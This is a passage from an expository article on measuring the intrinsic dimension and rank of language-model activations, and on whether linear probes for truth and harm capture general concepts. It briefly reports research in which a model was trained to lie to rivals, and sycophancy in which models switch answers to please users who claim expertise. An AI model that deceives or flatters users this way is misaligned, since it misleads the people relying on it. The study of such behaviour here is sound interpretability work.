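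Uneven density can also cause errors in both directions. A point inside a dense clump has many neighbours nearby and few beyond, so the count grows slowly with distance and the estimate is too low. A point just outside a clump has few neighbours until the search radius reaches the clump, and then the count jumps and the estimate is too high. More points lie inside clumps than just outside them, so the overall estimate is usually too low, as it was for the skewed 20-dimensional balls.

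Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux also tested how curvature and noise interact. They drew 1,000 points from a five-dimensional sphere in 10 coordinates and varied its radius from 0.01 to 100. A smaller sphere is more strongly curved, but the estimates hardly changed, because a neighbourhood of a given number of points covers the same share of the sphere at any size. Then they added noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.09. All eight estimators gave higher values as the noise increased, and TwoNN was among the most sensitive. The same noise raised the estimates more on a smaller sphere. Small neighbourhoods are mostly noise and large ones are not flat, a problem they call the "noise curvature dilemma".

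The comparison between spheres doesn't isolate curvature, though. Halving the radius also halves the distance between neighbours, so the same noise is twice as large relative to that distance. For an estimator that uses only ratios of distances, a sphere of radius 0.5 with noise of 0.05 is the same as a sphere of radius 1 with noise of 0.1, so noise alone would produce the faster rise.

A circle of radius 1 with the noise from Adly's test shows how severe the dilemma can be. The table shows the local dimension of a noiseless circle multiplied by the noise factor from Capelli's formula.

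| Distance r | Share of the circle within r | Curvature alone | Noise alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16% | 1.02 | 1.64 | 1.7 |
| 1.0 | 33% | 1.10 | 1.16 | 1.3 |
| 1.5 | 54% | 1.34 | 1.07 | 1.4 |

The lowest estimate at any distance is about 1.28, which rounds to the correct dimension of 1, so a well-chosen scale can still give the right answer here. But that scale requires a neighbourhood containing about 167 of the 500 points, whereas TwoNN uses only two neighbours. With stronger noise or tighter bends, no scale would work.

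### A curve that counts characters

To predict where lines end in text with a fixed width, a language model needs some record of how many characters the current line already contains. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, this representation is strongly curved. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, re-wrapped prose at widths of 15 to 150 characters and averaged the model's residual stream activations after layer 2 for each character count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages lie along a twisting curve. Its intrinsic dimension is 1 because the character count alone determines the position on the curve. But capturing 95% of the variance takes six principal components, so the effective rank at that threshold is 6.

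Both numbers are correct. Like the twisted ring of head-direction cells, the curve is one-dimensional, but each bend takes it into new directions, and the linear count includes all of them.

Gurnee and colleagues explain why a model would represent a simple quantity along a curve. A straight line would have to be very long to keep 150 neighbouring counts distinguishable despite noise, and the activations at one end would be much larger than at the other. Giving every count its own perpendicular direction would take 150 dimensions. A curve in a few dimensions can keep neighbouring counts similar and others well separated, without large differences in vector length. Fitting the counts into so few dimensions also produces ripples, in which the similarity between two counts' vectors falls below zero and then rises again as the counts get further apart. The researchers found the same pattern when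 they simulated 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, with each point attracted to its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled by the rest.

The extra dimensions also help with computation. Attention heads rotate the curve for the current count to align, with a small offset, with a similar curve for the line width. The curves match most closely when the line of text is nearly full. This comparison would not work if the count were represented in one dimension, because a linear operation could then only stretch or shift the values.

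The number of directions used in a probe or an intervention is easy to confuse with the intrinsic dimension or the rank. After layer 1, a single linear direction predicts the count with an $R^2$ of 0.985, even though the counts don't lie on a straight line. Replacing the part of the activation within the six-dimensional subspace was enough to change where the model broke the line, so six directions are sufficient, but five might be too. Someone who reported only the intrinsic dimension of 1 might wrongly conclude that one direction is enough to control the model's count. Reporting only the rank of 6 might lead to the mistaken conclusion that the model tracks six separate quantities.

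It would also be hard to get the value of 1 from an actual estimator. TwoNN would fail on the 150 averages because they are not a random sample. They come at regular intervals along the curve, so most have one neighbour on each side at nearly the same distance. A ratio of 1.02 between those distances corresponds to an estimate of about 50. Random points on the same curve would avoid this problem, as long as the distances between neighbours were small compared with the ripples.

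Individual activations are further from the ideal curve. Gurnee and colleagues trained probes to identify the exact character count and found a typical error of about 5 characters, which they regard as a sign of "intrinsic noise" in the representation.

### What noise means in a deterministic network

A language model's activations have almost no measurement noise, because the same text produces the same activation every time, apart from tiny rounding differences. The scatter around the character-count curve comes mostly from other features of the input. Two lines that are both 42 characters long can differ in topic, grammar and final word, and all of these affect the activation. This variation counts as noise only because the researcher is studying character counts. In a study of topics, the character count would be part of the noise.

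This kind of noise doesn't have the form that Capelli's derivation assumes, with equal and independent variation in every coordinate. Part of the argument still works if the other features add a total variance V that is independent of the feature of interest. The term $2Ds^2$ then becomes 2V. But the noise has to add nearly the same amount to every squared distance, and for normally distributed noise the relative variation in that amount is

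$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\mathrm{PR}}}$$

where PR is the participation ratio of the noise. If the noise is spread over 800 directions, the variation is 5%, and the formula is a good approximation. If it is concentrated in 8 directions, the variation is 50%, and noise can easily change which activations are neighbours. The estimate then describes a mixture of the feature of interest and whatever else varies among the texts.

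Averaging avoids much of this problem. If Gurnee and colleagues average 100 independent activations with the same character count, the scatter around the curve becomes ten times smaller. But they need to know the count for every activation, so averaging works only for features that researchers can already label. The result also describes the averages rather than the individual activations that a nearest-neighbour estimator would normally use.

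Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, is more optimistic about individual activations. Mabrok took about 1,800 activations per layer from six models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and TwoNN's peak estimates were all between 19 and 22. To measure curvature, Mabrok fitted a flat subspace to each activation's neighbourhood and computed the share of variance outside it. This share was on the order of 0.00001, which Mabrok takes as support for the estimators' assumption of local flatness.

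If the small share of variance outside the subspace is representative of how the neighbourhoods vary, it is evidence against both strong curvature and strong noise, since noise in every coordinate would also put variance there. But the share can be tiny because a few directions have very large variance. The data could still curve into the remaining directions, or have enough noise in them to affect the distances between close neighbours. Comparing the variance outside the subspace with the squared distances between neighbours would be a more convincing check.

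### Errors in both directions and the meaning of a plateau

Whether a suspiciously low or high estimate is an error depends on the distance at which researchers measured it:

| Source of error | Effect on the estimate | Distances most affected | Effect of more points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in many coordinates | Too high | Short | Error grows |
| Layers or loops that pass close together | Too high | Wide | Error shrinks |
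| Gentle curvature | Too high or too low | Wide | Error shrinks |
| Edges of the cloud | Too low | Wide | Error shrinks |
| Uneven density | Usually too low | Wide | Error shrinks |
| Real directions with little variation | Too low | Wide | Error shrinks |

Noise is unlikely to explain a low estimate for a model's activations. The more serious concern is that the neighbours are too far apart to reveal directions in which the activations vary little. Noise matters more when someone interprets a high estimate, or a rise in the estimate between layers, as a sign of richer representations.

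The first and last rows of the table are hard to distinguish in practice because the estimate rises in both cases as neighbours get closer. On the thin strip from the earlier example, the variation across the width could be a second dimension or measurement error, and the points would look the same either way. In a language model, a small variation in activations might reflect an accident of wording or the difference between a true statement and a false one.

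Researchers often look for a plateau, a range of neighbourhood sizes over which the estimate barely changes. Cheng and colleagues chose k this way. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux automate the choice for estimators with an adjustable neighbourhood. Their method calculates the standard deviation of the estimates over every three successive sizes and selects the steadiest stretch, or averages over all the sizes if no stretch stands out. For the noisy one-dimensional helix with 2,000 points, the MLE still gave 1.9 with this method. Local PCA, which counts the large principal components in each neighbourhood, gave 2.9.

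Capelli's approximation shows how a stable value can be wrong. When curvature raises the estimate, the two errors together have the form

$$a r^2 + \frac{b}{r^2}$$

where a depends on curvature and b on noise. This sum is smallest, and so changes most slowly with r, at the distance where the two terms are equal. The total error there is $2\sqrt{ab}$, which is not zero. The noisy circle is an example, since its estimate levels off near 1.3 and then rises again.

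A plateau is still useful evidence. If the estimate stays near 12 while the neighbour distance grows several-fold, the number of neighbours grows roughly as the twelfth power of distance across that range. Errors that change with distance are unlikely to cancel at every distance. But a plateau over a narrow range is much weaker evidence, and in high dimensions the range is usually narrow. In 12 dimensions, the 64th neighbour is only about 40% farther away than the first, so even Gride's six doubling scales cover little more than the distances TwoNN uses.

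Even with a wide plateau, the activations could vary in further directions that appear only at shorter distances, and those smaller variations could matter for the model's computation.

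## Whether the number describes the concept or the sentences sampled

Even if a researcher has dealt with sample size, noise and curvature, and the activations for 10,000 statements really do vary in 12 directions, that number describes only those statements. Another 10,000 statements might give 5 or 40 at the same layer. If every statement has the form "The city of [city] is in [country]", only the two names vary, so the activations can't show anything the model represents that doesn't depend on the names. Researchers who want to isolate a concept usually hold as much else constant as they can, which is good practice but also lowers the dimension they find.

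### Templates with few free slots

In *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime*, Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024) measured how much intrinsic dimension estimates depend on the sentences sampled. Their sentences follow a 17-word template with 12 slots, such as a nationality, a job or an animal, and each slot has 50 possible words. In one dataset, they chose all 12 words independently. In the others, they tied neighbouring slots in groups of two, three or four, so that "strong" might always come with "Thai" and "doctor". This left 6, 4 or 3 free choices per sentence without changing how common each word was.

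The experiment used 10,000 sentences of each kind and kept the last token's activation from each sentence. In every model tested, the TwoNN estimate and the effective rank at 99% of the variance both fell as the number of free choices fell.

One free choice can add several dimensions, because the jobs or animals that can fill a slot differ in many ways. In the Pythia models, the TwoNN estimates for 12 and 3 free choices differed by about 25, although the number of choices differed by only 9.

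The samples differ even before a model processes them. Three free choices allow only 125,000 possible sentences, and a typical sentence has about 12 others in the sample that differ from it in a single choice. With 12 free choices, the number of possible sentences rises to about $2.4 \times 10^{20}$, and a sentence usually shares only three or four of its 12 chosen words with the most similar other sentence in the sample.

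The estimates were already in the same order at the start of training, when the models had learned almost nothing about language. TwoNN also gave similar values for models with very different numbers of coordinates. Lee and colleagues suggest that capable models recover the few degrees of freedom behind the sentences, but a simpler explanation is that the same sentences limit every model in the same way. This could also be why Joshi and colleagues, who gave every model the same questions, found similar dimensions in so many of them.

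The linear count depended even more on the text. Lee and colleagues compressed each dataset with gzip, a file-compression program. In seven of the nine models, the rank correlation between compressed file size and effective rank was at least 0.86, so one could predict fairly well which dataset would have the higher rank without running the model. TwoNN estimates showed no such relation.

TwoNN estimates depend both on how the sentences vary and on what the model has learned to do with them. When Lee and colleagues shuffled the words within each sentence, the estimates fell to a narrow, low range, while the effective rank rose. This drop appeared only after about 1,000 training steps, around the time the models' language abilities began to improve.

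### How a simple task limits dimension in the brain

Neuroscientists often record from a hundred neurons and find that most of the variance lies in a few dimensions. Gao, Trautmann and colleagues (2017) argue in *A theory of multineuronal dimensionality, dynamics and measurement* that this usually happens because the tasks are simple.

Suppose a monkey reaches for a target, which takes a time T. Brain activity needs some time τ to change appreciably, so during one reach it can turn into a new dimension only about T/τ times. If the monkey reaches in several directions, the angle of the reach adds more variation. But similar angles produce similar activity, so this extra variation is limited too. Gao and colleagues call the overall limit the neural task complexity, or NTC:

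$$\mathrm{NTC} = C \prod_{k} \frac{L_k}{\lambda_k}$$

Here $L_k$ is the range of the k-th task variable, $\lambda_k$ is how far that variable can change before the activity looks different, and C is a constant. They prove that the participation ratio D of activity from M neurons satisfies

$$D \le \min\{M, \mathrm{NTC}\}$$

For reaches in all directions, the NTC is $4T/(\tau\Delta)$, where Δ is the angle over which activity stays similar. Gao and colleagues applied this formula to recordings from two monkeys, whose reaches took about 600 milliseconds.

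| | Monkey H | Monkey G |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded neurons | 109 | 42 |
| τ, in milliseconds | 126 | 146 |
| Δ, in radians | 1.82 | 1.91 |
| NTC | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| Participation ratio | 7.1 | 4.6 |

Both participation ratios are far below the number of neurons but fairly close to the NTC. Discarding up to two-thirds of the neurons hardly changed the dimension, while analysing shorter stretches of a reach lowered it. Gao and colleagues conclude that the dimension is about as high as the task and the smoothness of the activity allow, though monkey G's value is only about half the limit. A low dimension points to a further constraint in the brain circuit only if it is well below both the number of neurons and the NTC. Researchers would need a more complex task, rather than more neurons, to find richer activity.

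The limit depends on the brain as well as the task, because τ and Δ come from the brain. Surya Ganguli, who co-wrote the paper, says in the Simons Foundation's *The Dimension Question* that dimension depends on both the task's complexity and how the brain encodes the task.

For a finite set of P stimuli, the NTC is P, which limits the participation ratio. Fifty prompts therefore can't give a participation ratio above 50, even in a model with 4,096 coordinates. With 10,000 prompts this limit rarely matters, but near-copies add very little, so 10,000 slight variations on 20 sentences could behave more like 20 stimuli.

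Gao and colleagues' theorem concerns the participation ratio, not nearest-neighbour estimates, but Jazayeri and Ostojic make a similar argument about intrinsic dimension. When an animal sees striped patterns that differ only in orientation, activity in its primary visual cortex lies along a circle, which has an intrinsic dimension of 1. They expect a higher dimension for natural images, which vary in many more ways. Concluding from the circle that this part of the brain represents only orientation would be a mistake. Inferring a compact concept of truth from statements that all share one template risks the same mistake.

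### Statements that come in pairs

The way a dataset's sentences are arranged can also lower the estimate. The following calculation is a hypothetical illustration.

Many truth datasets contain pairs such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". Suppose each statement's nearest neighbour is its partner, at distance 1, and the next neighbour is a statement about something else, at distance 2. Every ratio μ is then 2, and the maximum-likelihood version of TwoNN gives

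$$\hat d = \frac{1}{\ln 2} \approx 1.4$$

The topics of the statements could vary in 5 directions or 500, and the estimate would still be 1.4. It depends only on how much farther away the next neighbour is:

| Distance to the next neighbour, with the partner at 1 | TwoNN estimate |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | 10.5 |
| 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 0.6 |

The calculation uses only the distance between the partners in each pair, so it would also give 1.4 if every pair differed along its own direction. The estimate therefore can't show that there is a single truth direction.

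Even a few close pairs can lower the estimate substantially. Suppose one statement in ten has a partner like this and the rest lie in a 20-dimensional cloud, where ln μ averages 0.05. The overall average is then 0.1 × 0.693 + 0.9 × 0.05, or about 0.114, which gives an estimate of about 9 instead of 20. TwoNN's line fit would be less affected because it leaves out the largest tenth of the ratios, but its estimate would also be too low if half the statements had close partners.

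Researchers can avoid this by keeping one randomly chosen statement from each pair. Cho and colleagues estimated an intrinsic dimension of 8 to 12 from correct and incorrect answers to the same questions, so this effect may partly explain their result. They averaged over 5 to 20 neighbours, so a single close neighbour matters less than in TwoNN, but several answers to one question could still lower the estimate.

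### Probes that share a comparison set

A similar problem can affect the rank of a set of probes. Shah and colleagues found that one component held 95% of the energy, or total squared size, of their 55 probe vectors for harm. All 55 probes used the same 10 ordinary prompts for contrast, taken from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, and this may have contributed to the result.

Let each probe vector be

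$$w_i = c + e_i$$

where c is common to all the probes and the $e_i$ are independent parts of equal length, nearly perpendicular to c and to each other. The cosine between any two probes is then

$$\rho = \frac{\|c\|^2}{\|c\|^2 + \|e\|^2}$$

If we scale the vectors to the same length, the largest component holds a share of the energy equal to

$$\frac{1 + 54\rho}{55}$$

This reaches 95% when ρ is about 0.95, which requires c to be about 4.3 times as long as each $e_i$. The calculation does not depend on what c encodes. If each probe is the average activation for one kind of harm minus the average for the safe prompts, c is the average over all the harmful prompts minus the average over the 10 safe ones. It could encode harm or anything else that distinguishes the harmful prompts from the safe ones, such as their phrasing.

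Chance alone can produce part of c. If the harmful and safe prompts came from the same source, the average of the 10 safe prompts would still be slightly off by chance, and all 55 vectors would share that error. Each vector would also have an error of about the same size from its own 10 harmful prompts. The cosine between probes would therefore be about 0.5, and one component would hold 51% of the energy. If every probe had its own safe prompts, that share would be about 2%.

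Reaching 95% would still take about 50 components in this case, so sampling error alone can't explain Shah and colleagues' rank of 1. Their harmful and safe prompts must also have differed systematically, but we can't tell from the rank whether that difference was harm.

Centring the 55 vectors, which means subtracting their average from each, removes the common part, c. In this example the rank would jump from 1 to 52, which would show that the low rank came entirely from c. Centring can't show whether c is a harm direction or an artefact, because it would remove either one completely. If the rank stayed low after centring, the differences between kinds of harm would lie in a few directions, and a shared comparison set couldn't explain that.

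Researchers can identify the common part by changing the prompts. They could take safe prompts from five very different sources and use each source for 11 of the probes. They could also keep the original safe prompts and replace the harmful ones with prompts on 55 harmless topics. The table gives the expected rank at 95% for the two extreme cases.

| Test | If c encodes harm | If c encodes "unlike the safe prompts" |
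|---|---|---|
| Original 55 probes | 1 | 1 |
| Centring the vectors | 52 | 52 |
| Five sources of safe prompts | 1 | 5 |
| 55 harmless topics | 50 or more | 1 |

The truth could also lie in between, with both harm and phrasing contributing to c.

### Evidence from changing the prompts

There is good evidence that harm probes can learn differences in style between malicious and safe prompts. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to distinguish malicious prompts from those in Alpaca or Dolly, another collection of ordinary instructions. The probes correctly classified at least 98.6% of the original malicious prompts. The researchers then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content while keeping the grammar and length, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still classified 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts as malicious.

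When GPT-4o also reworded the harmless prompts, the probes classified 83% to 100% of them correctly. The content was harmless both times, so the original phrasing must have caused most of the errors. On data like the training data, simple classifiers that only counted words and short phrases were 84% to 100% accurate, nearly as accurate as the probes.

These experiments make it plausible that Shah and colleagues' common direction encodes phrasing, especially since their probes also did much worse on new data. The experiments don't prove this, because they used the last layer and didn't measure the rank of a set of probes.

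Better-matched prompts give a more encouraging result. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) used XSTest, whose safe and unsafe prompts share alarming words, as in killing a Python process and killing a person. Tsatsos always tested the probes on types of prompt absent from their training data. In four base models, the probes had AUCs 0.15 to 0.20 higher than the best text-only classifier, so they used information beyond the alarming words.

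Tsatsos then tested the same probes on prompts from two other sources. The probes outperformed the text classifier by 0.03 to 0.20, and they flagged 29% to 42% of the benign prompts that sounded harmful. Tsatsos concludes that the probes partly detect the appearance of harm. *Prompted to Discriminate*, a 2026 follow-up, adds a classification instruction after each prompt. This makes probes transfer better, but the paper does not claim that they detect true harmfulness.

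### Truth directions and the choice of sentences

Small changes to the sentences can also change how many dimensions truth seems to have. Vicidomini's July 2026 paper has the clearest examples. They come from one independent researcher and models with about 3 billion parameters or fewer, so they need replication, especially in larger models.

The full stop at the end of a statement is one example. If both sentences in a pair end with a full stop, they share the same last token, so any difference in its activation must come from earlier in the sentence. Without full stops, Vicidomini took activations from the answer words themselves, and truth looked one-dimensional in all six models tested. A single direction could separate true from false statements slightly better than chance (an average AUC of 0.534) at the embedding layer, before the model had processed the sentence.

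The range of facts matters too. The table gives the AUCs for Qwen2.5-1.5B, with the full stop included.

| Statements | Pairs | Single direction | Full probe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar facts | 45 | 0.938 | 0.989 | 0.051 |
| CounterFact | 250 | 0.792 | 0.854 | 0.062 |
| CounterFact and TruthfulQA mixed | 250 | 0.638 | 0.841 | 0.203 |

CounterFact contains many obscure facts, and the model correctly completed only 32% of a sample. Vicidomini argues that truth takes up more dimensions when the model knows less. The first two gaps are weak evidence for this, because they differ by only 0.011, and Vicidomini puts the sampling error of one AUC at about 0.022 for 250 pairs. The increase to 0.203 is much more convincing. It suggests that the best direction varies with the material, so a single direction fitted to a mixture does badly.

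One kind of fact can also dominate a mixture. An earlier analysis pooled data from eight kinds of fact, leaving out the full stop. The direction for the pooled data had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the direction for one kind, the continent a place belongs to.

Negation has an even larger effect. When Vicidomini included both affirmative and negated pairs, the leading direction had a cosine of 0.96 with what the paper calls the polarity direction and only 0.16 with the general truth direction. Let $t_A$ be the average difference between true and false affirmative statements, and $t_N$ the same difference for negated statements. The truth direction is proportional to $t_A + t_N$, and the polarity direction to $t_A - t_N$. (This design follows Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, who had found a two-dimensional truth subspace.)

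We can see why polarity came first from the cosine between $t_A$ and $t_N$, which was −0.415. If they have the same length, then

$$\frac{\|t_A - t_N\|^2}{\|t_A + t_N\|^2} = \frac{1 + 0.415}{1 - 0.415} \approx 2.4$$

The polarity direction therefore has about 2.4 times the energy of the truth direction when the sample has equal numbers of affirmative and negated pairs. If the sample had only affirmative pairs, the leading direction would be close to $t_A$, and a researcher might reasonably call it truth.

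The leading direction, called the polarity direction, separates sentences that contain the fitting word from those that don't, whether or not they are true. Writing out $t_A - t_N$ shows that "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is not a star" fall on one side, and "The Sun is a planet" and "The Sun is not a planet" fall on the other. Despite its name, then, the direction doesn't simply separate affirmative from negated sentences.

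The results support the claim that one direction captures most of the linear signal in affirmative statements of familiar facts. This claim is narrower than Vicidomini's conclusion that truth is one-dimensional.

### Controls for the choice of sentences

For an estimate that uses no labels, the most useful control is a matched set of sentences without the concept. Suppose a mixture of true and false statements gives an estimate of 12. Researchers could run the same estimator on an equal number of true statements with the same template and vocabulary, or on statements about invented cities, whose truth or falsity the model can't have learned. If the control also gives 12, the original estimate is no reason to think that truth has 12 dimensions. For harm, Wang and colleagues' rewritten prompts are a good example of such a control, since they keep the phrasing and change the content.

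Shuffling the labels is a useful check on any method that fits directions to labels. Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, used partial least squares to predict numbers such as birth years and populations from activations for 1,000 people or places at a time. In the models they tested, two to six directions were generally enough to reach 95% of the best fit. The method found no predictive subspace when they shuffled the labels or replaced the activations with random vectors, so overfitting can't explain their result.

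But shuffled labels can't rule out a real difference between the sentences that has nothing to do with the concept. If the true statements in a dataset are longer than the false ones, a probe can use length, and shuffling the labels breaks their link to length as well as to truth. The check can also fail to test the direction itself. For Vicidomini's direction, swapping "true" and "false" within a pair only reverses the sign of the difference between the two activations. The direction stays exactly the same, so the shuffled comparison tests only its orientation and the choice of layer.

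Researchers should also vary the templates. The intrinsic dimension of all the activations will probably rise as more parts of the sentence change, as Lee and colleagues found, so a rise isn't evidence against a compact representation of the concept. A better test is to find the concept's directions with some templates and try them on others, including negated sentences and sentences with different final words. If two directions are enough within each template but ten are needed across all of them, each template's two directions are specific to that template.

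The comparison set should also be varied. A probe for harm should distinguish harmful questions from ordinary instructions, harmless questions with alarming words, and harmless questions written in the style of the harmful ones. If the same few directions still separate the classes when both the templates and the comparison sets are new, the number of directions is much more likely to describe the concept than the original sentences.

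## Whether a low-dimensional representation is one shared concept

Suppose a researcher has established that 12 directions of variation reflect truth rather than the particular sentences sampled. The model might have one representation of truth, or separate compact ones for geography, arithmetic and medicine. The researcher can't tell which from the dimension alone, as three artificial examples show.

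### Three misleading clouds

Suppose activations for false statements form a cloud that varies in ten directions, with a variance of 1 in each, and activations for true statements form an identical cloud 20 units away along an eleventh axis. Each point's nearest neighbours lie in its own cloud, so, sampling bias aside, TwoNN gives 10 whether the second cloud is 20 units away, 200 units away or absent. That estimate is correct, because the two clouds together have an intrinsic dimension of 10. But a local estimator misses the eleventh axis, which contains everything that distinguishes true from false.

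| Measure | One cloud | Two clouds, 20 units apart |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour dimension | 10 | 10 |
| Participation ratio | 10 | 1.2 |
| Effective rank at 95% | 10 | 6 |
| Directions to swap to turn false into true | Not applicable | 1 |

The linear measures do respond to the shift, but in a confusing way. Adding the concept lowers the participation ratio because the eleventh axis has a variance of 100, ten times as much as the other axes combined. Cho and colleagues found that activations for correct and incorrect answers differ mainly in their averages, so real activations may resemble this example, though with much more overlap between the two groups.

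In the second example, the points lie on three separate line segments, each running from 10 to 20 along its own axis. Each segment could be a model's confidence in a different subject, with no connection between them. A point's neighbours are all on its own segment, so the nearest-neighbour estimate is 1, while the linear rank is 3. With 55 such segments, the estimate would still be 1 and the rank would be 55.

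A high rank with an intrinsic dimension of 1 can also come from a single variable. One variable describes a helix, for example, just as one variable describes the curve for character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The helix has an intrinsic dimension of 1 and a rank of 3, as the three lines do, so these two numbers alone can't distinguish them.

The third example has two properties that always occur together in the data. Let an activation be

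$$x = a\,u + b\,v$$

where u and v are perpendicular directions and a and b are each +1 or −1. If a always equals b in the sample, all the activations lie along u + v. Every method finds one direction, and a probe along it works perfectly for both properties. Now suppose that b is the opposite of a in new data. The probe's score becomes

$$a\left(\|u\|^2 - \|v\|^2\right)$$

If v is longer than u, the probe gets the first property backwards every time.

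In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) created a similar situation in real models. The system prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should report it truthfully to an ally but give the opposite value to a rival. With allies, the true bit and the prescribed answer always match. Jayabahu trained a Gemma-2-9B model with rewards until it lied to rivals every time. At the final layer, a truth probe trained only on conversations with allies had an AUC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation had an AUC of 1.000.

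The probe's AUC of 0.006 for the truth with rivals is equivalent to an AUC of 0.994 for the prescribed answer, which is always the opposite of the truth with rivals. The 0.006 therefore doesn't show that the model had hidden the truth. The experiment is limited because the second probe had about twice as many training examples and may have been reading a copy of the bit from the prompt. The outcome also varied between models. In two models that gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, probes trained on allies still tracked the truth, with AUCs of 0.815 and 0.969. The training labels alone therefore don't determine which property a probe will follow.

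### From one truth direction to two

Research on truth directions met a form of this problem early on. Probes trained on affirmative statements often failed on negated ones, which seemed to count against a general representation of truth. In 2024, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failure with two directions. Let τ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The part of the activation that depends on truth is then roughly

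$$\tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

where $t_G$ is the general truth direction and $t_P$ is the polarity direction from Vicidomini's analysis. In affirmative statements, τ and τp are always equal, so a probe learns the sum of the two directions, as in the third example. Negated statements separate them.

The case for a shared concept became stronger even though the number of dimensions rose from one to two, because one of the two, the general direction, worked for both affirmative and negated statements. The classifier in *Truth is Universal* was 94% accurate on simple statements and 95% accurate on lies that a model told in more realistic scenarios, where ordinary logistic regression reached 79%. Vicidomini later found in a small model that the general direction had an AUC of 0.954 on negated statements. When a reader of Bürger's Alignment Forum summary of the work asked whether the general direction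 was an elementary feature or a combination of others, Bürger conceded that the experiments couldn't rule out a combination.

The number of truth-related dimensions may also vary across layers. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) measured how much of the truth-related variance each direction explained in Llama-3.1-8B. At layer 7, $t_P$ explained about 38% and $t_G$ about 10%. At layer 12, the layer used in the earlier work, each explained about a third. $t_G$ then became dominant in the middle layers. These changes suggest that the two-dimensional subspace is a stage in the model's processing.

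Results on simple facts support the idea of a general truth direction. A probe trained on affirmative statements about cities classified negated ones almost entirely backwards in layers 4 to 10, but worked on them in the middle layers. Poulis and colleagues found less generalization on harder statements. They trained a probe on statements about how many of two listed cities are in a country, then tested it on lists of five. Its AUC was 0.57, while a probe trained on lists of five reached 0.82. The model's activations therefore contained the answer, but the first probe's direction did not capture most of it.

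The truth direction also depended heavily on the prompt. When Poulis and colleagues put the question "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement, the truth direction became almost perpendicular to the one they found without the question. Directions from differently worded questions were closely aligned with each other. Adding a question also helped some probes transfer between tasks. Probes trained on sums with two operations worked poorly on city facts when there was no question, but had an average AUC of 0.96 when there was one.

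A researcher could therefore find one truth direction or several in the same model, depending on the layer and prompt. The results for difficulty are less clear than those for prompts, because the harder statements were also longer. The largest model had 9 billion parameters, and the experiments didn't test whether any of the directions affected its answers.

### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

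Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that both sides of the debate are partly right, because a model has some truth directions that work in every domain, some that work in a few and some that work in only one.

They tested this with two datasets about lying and with true and false statements of five kinds: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. In the sycophancy dataset, the model answered a science question, then answered it again after a user who claimed expertise suggested an answer. Switching to the user's answer counted as a lie. In the other dataset, the prompt asked the model to speak as a dishonest person, so a true statement counted as the lie because it went against what the user expected.

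In Llama-3.3-70B, every probe had an AUC above 0.95 in its own domain. Probes trained on any one of the five kinds of truth also worked well on the other four, but scored only about 0.55 on the two kinds of lying. The probe trained on lies against expectation scored about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth, as one would expect if it had partly learned literal truth with the sign reversed.

These failures may not show different notions of truth. In the sycophancy dataset, the probe has to detect whether the model abandoned its earlier answer, not whether a statement is true. A model could have one general representation of truth and a separate one for giving in to a user. The transfer across five kinds of statement is therefore better evidence about how the model represents truth, and it favours a general representation.

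The sycophancy gap may also come from training the model as a chat assistant. In the 70-billion-parameter model, probes trained on four of the five kinds of truth had an AUC of 0.74 on sycophancy before that training and 0.62 after it. Ying and colleagues think this change may help explain why chat models flatter users more.

### What a joint probe can show

When Ying and colleagues trained a single probe on all the domains, it did about as well in each domain as a probe trained on that domain alone. They conclude that a general truth direction exists and that training on one domain fails to find it.

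But a joint probe can succeed even if no general direction exists. Suppose three domains have perpendicular truth directions $u_1$, $u_2$ and $u_3$, and statements in one domain don't vary along the other two directions. A probe along $u_1 + u_2 + u_3$ would classify the statements in all three domains perfectly. The probe would be a sum of three detectors, and the model might never use that sum. Ying and colleagues suggest that their general directions may be combinations of specific ones.

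A better test is to leave one domain out of the training data. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, did this with seven question datasets, including trivia, biology and mathematics. A probe trained on six datasets did much worse on the seventh than a probe trained on the seventh itself. They then combined the other six datasets' probes, using labels from the seventh to choose the best weights. Even this combination did worse than the seventh dataset's own probe, so that probe's direction wasn't just a mixture of the others.

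Azizian and colleagues also found that training on all seven datasets worked about as well as adding up seven separately trained probes, as expected from the example with three perpendicular directions. That example looks fairly realistic, because their plots of the activations show separate clusters for biology and mathematics, while the difference between correct and incorrect answers is much less visible. The three factual recall datasets were an exception, as their probes transferred well to each other.

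However, Cho and colleagues' joint probes worked fairly well on datasets left out of training, at least in instruction-tuned models. The results may differ partly because the probes had to detect different things. Azizian and colleagues' probes predicted whether the model's own answer was correct, while Cho and colleagues mostly used ready-made answers. A model can represent that a statement is false without representing that it has just made a calculation error.

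Ying and colleagues have better evidence that specific directions exist alongside general ones. They first ran iterative nullspace projection on all the domains together, which gave five perpendicular directions. The first had an accuracy of at least 0.85 in every domain. They then removed further directions that only some domains shared. New probes trained on what remained of the activations were still accurate in their own domain but close to chance in the others.

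"One general direction" is therefore an odd description even of the general part, since several perpendicular directions could serve the same purpose. The specific directions also call for caution, because a language model wrote most of the statements, and Ying and colleagues warn that they may contain subtle biases. A direction that works for only one dataset could reflect a quirk in how that dataset's false statements were written.

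### Why perpendicular probes may still agree

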